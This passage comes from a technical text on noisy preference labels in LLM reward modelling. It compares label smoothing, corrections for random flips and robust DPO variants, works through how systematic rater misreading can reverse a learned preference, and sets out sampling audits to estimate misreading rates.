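The second term is the penalty the model would receive if the label were reversed. The weights depend on ε, the developer's estimate of the share of labels flipped at random.

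| Method | u | v | Weights if ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Label smoothing | 1 − ε | ε | 0.9 and 0.1 |
| Correction for random flips | (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) | −ε/(1 − 2ε) | 1.125 and −0.125 |

Label smoothing makes the model less certain of every label by training it towards a probability of 1 − ε instead of 1 (Deng, Bai and colleagues, 2025, *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*). The correction in the last row does the opposite, enlarging margins to undo the shrinkage that random flips cause. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that this correction fails at ε = 0.5, where the labels are pure noise, and that most real noise rates are between 5 and 20 percent.

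These losses add almost no computation to training, but the developer has to guess ε. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, designed a loss meant to tolerate too high a guess. It builds the random-flip formula into the penalty, so training fits the reward model to the margin that would have produced the observed labels after flipping. They flipped 40 percent of the labels in the TL;DR summary dataset and used reward models to choose the best of 20 responses from a 3-billion-parameter model. The chosen response beat the model's default response 77.5 percent of the time with their loss and 69.1 percent with ordinary training. Across two datasets and three flip rates, with GPT-5 as the judge, the average win rate was 79.4 percent for the new loss, 75.7 for label smoothing and 75.5 for ordinary training.

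Overestimating the share of flipped labels is tolerable only if every pair has a single right answer. If 82 percent of careful raters prefer A and no labels are flipped, a guess of 10 percent would make the model learn a preference for A of about 90 percent, shrinking the real minority who prefer B from 18 percent to about 10 percent.

Other methods try to identify which labels are wrong. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give every label its own adjustable error term and penalise the terms so that most stay at zero. They prove that this recovers the true scores if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset. A misreading that affects a fixed share of cases doesn't meet that condition, because the number of wrong labels grows as fast as the dataset. Pan and colleagues use consistency between similar cases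 to decide which labels to trust. Their method stayed accurate as the flip rate rose from 5 to 20 percent, and when flips were more common in one direction. But if all raters skip system messages, their labels are consistent across similar cases, so the method could trust labels that are wrong.

When labelling errors follow a pattern, a loss designed to tolerate noise can do worse than an ordinary one. In the experiment where label flips favoured shorter responses, Cho and colleagues found that one such loss, Dr.DPO, did worse than ordinary DPO once a fifth of the labels were wrong. Their own method, which gives less weight to pairs whose margin would collapse after a small change to the model, held up better. Pairs mislabelled because of a shared misreading might not have such fragile margins, because many labels support the same misreading.

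*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses the model's current margin to estimate whether each label is right, reversed or uninformative, and adjusts the training signal to match. Averaged over 57 combinations of dataset, model and test, the method beat ordinary DPO 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 55.5 percent for the next best method. But if most labels rest on a misreading, the careful labels will look reversed.

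### Why a reversed preference stays reversed

When 45 percent of raters misread the hospital case, 47.1 percent of the labels favour A and the reward model learns a margin of −0.12. If P is the share of labels for A, the correction for random flips trains the model towards

½ + (P − ½)/(1 − 2ε)

The correction divides by 1 − 2ε, which is positive for any ε below one half, so it can enlarge the lead of whichever response is ahead but can't reverse the order. Label smoothing multiplies by 1 − 2ε instead, so it can't reverse the order either.

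| Treatment of the labels | Learned margin for A |
|---|---|
| None | −0.12 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.3 | −0.05 |
| Correction for random flips, ε = 0.3 | −0.29 |
| Use only labels from raters who knew the user was a nurse | 1.50 |

The correction makes this case worse because it treats the careful raters' labels as noise. Setting ε above one half would put A ahead, but it would also reverse every case that raters had read correctly. Wang and colleagues allow the error rate to vary between cases but require it to stay below one half in each. This case breaks that condition, because 52.9 percent of its labels favour the wrong response.

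A correction that fits the error has to undo the misreading formula:

σ(d) = (P − mσ(d′))/(1 − m) = (0.471 − 0.45 × 0.047)/0.55 ≈ 0.818

This formula recovers the careful raters' preference exactly, but using it requires knowing how often raters misread this kind of case and what those who misread it prefer. To learn either, the developer has to find out what raters believed. A developer who knows this for every label can skip the formula and train on the careful raters' labels.

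### A small audit

An audit can estimate how common misreading is without covering the whole dataset. Suppose a developer draws 300 labels at random and compares each rater's description of the case with a reference reading, which takes 25 hours at five minutes a case. If auditors confirm that 18 of the labels rest on a misreading, the estimated misreading rate is 6 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 4 to 9 percent. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, recommend reporting such an interval and calculating it with an exact method, because the usual approximation works badly when errors are rare.

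The auditors could then show the 18 raters what they had missed and ask them to choose again. If five changed their answer, misreading would have produced wrong labels in about 1.7 percent of the sample, and about 28 percent of misreadings would have reversed the label. With only 18 misreadings, the interval around the 28 percent is wide, from about 10 to 54 percent, but even this rough estimate would be more than anyone has published.

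To estimate the error rate, auditors should check a random sample of labels. Klie and colleagues warn that labels picked by error-detection software give a biased estimate. Labels that a developer re-checks because raters disagreed or worked fast also give a biased estimate. The sampled labels should also be independent of one another. When one person ranks several responses at once, the comparisons taken from that ranking are not independent, so auditors should sample whole rankings instead of individual comparisons.

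A developer who only needs to accept or reject a batch can check fewer labels than one who needs to estimate its misreading rate. For example, auditors could check 100 labels and reject the batch if more than four rest on misreadings. This rule accepts about 95 percent of batches with a misreading rate of 2 percent, but only about 9 percent of batches with a rate of 8 percent. Klie and colleagues found that such plans can cut the number of checks by up to half with comparable guarantees.

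A general audit gives little information about how often raters misread rare kinds of case. An overall misreading rate of 6 percent is compatible with raters misreading nearly all cases of a rare kind. If one case in 50 resembles the hospital case, a sample of 300 will contain about six of them. If raters misread three of those six, the interval for the misreading rate in that kind of case runs from 12 to 88 percent. If only one case in 200 is of this kind, the sample has a 22 percent chance of containing none.

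The rare kind therefore needs its own sample. The developer can search for system messages that say who the users are and draw 100 of those cases at random, whatever their labels. If raters misread 45 of them, the interval is about 35 to 55 percent. That would show a serious problem, but not settle whether the rate exceeds the 41 percent at which the preference reverses in the hospital example. To include these cases in an overall estimate, the developer has to weight them by their share of the dataset, or the extra sample will make misreading look more common than it is.
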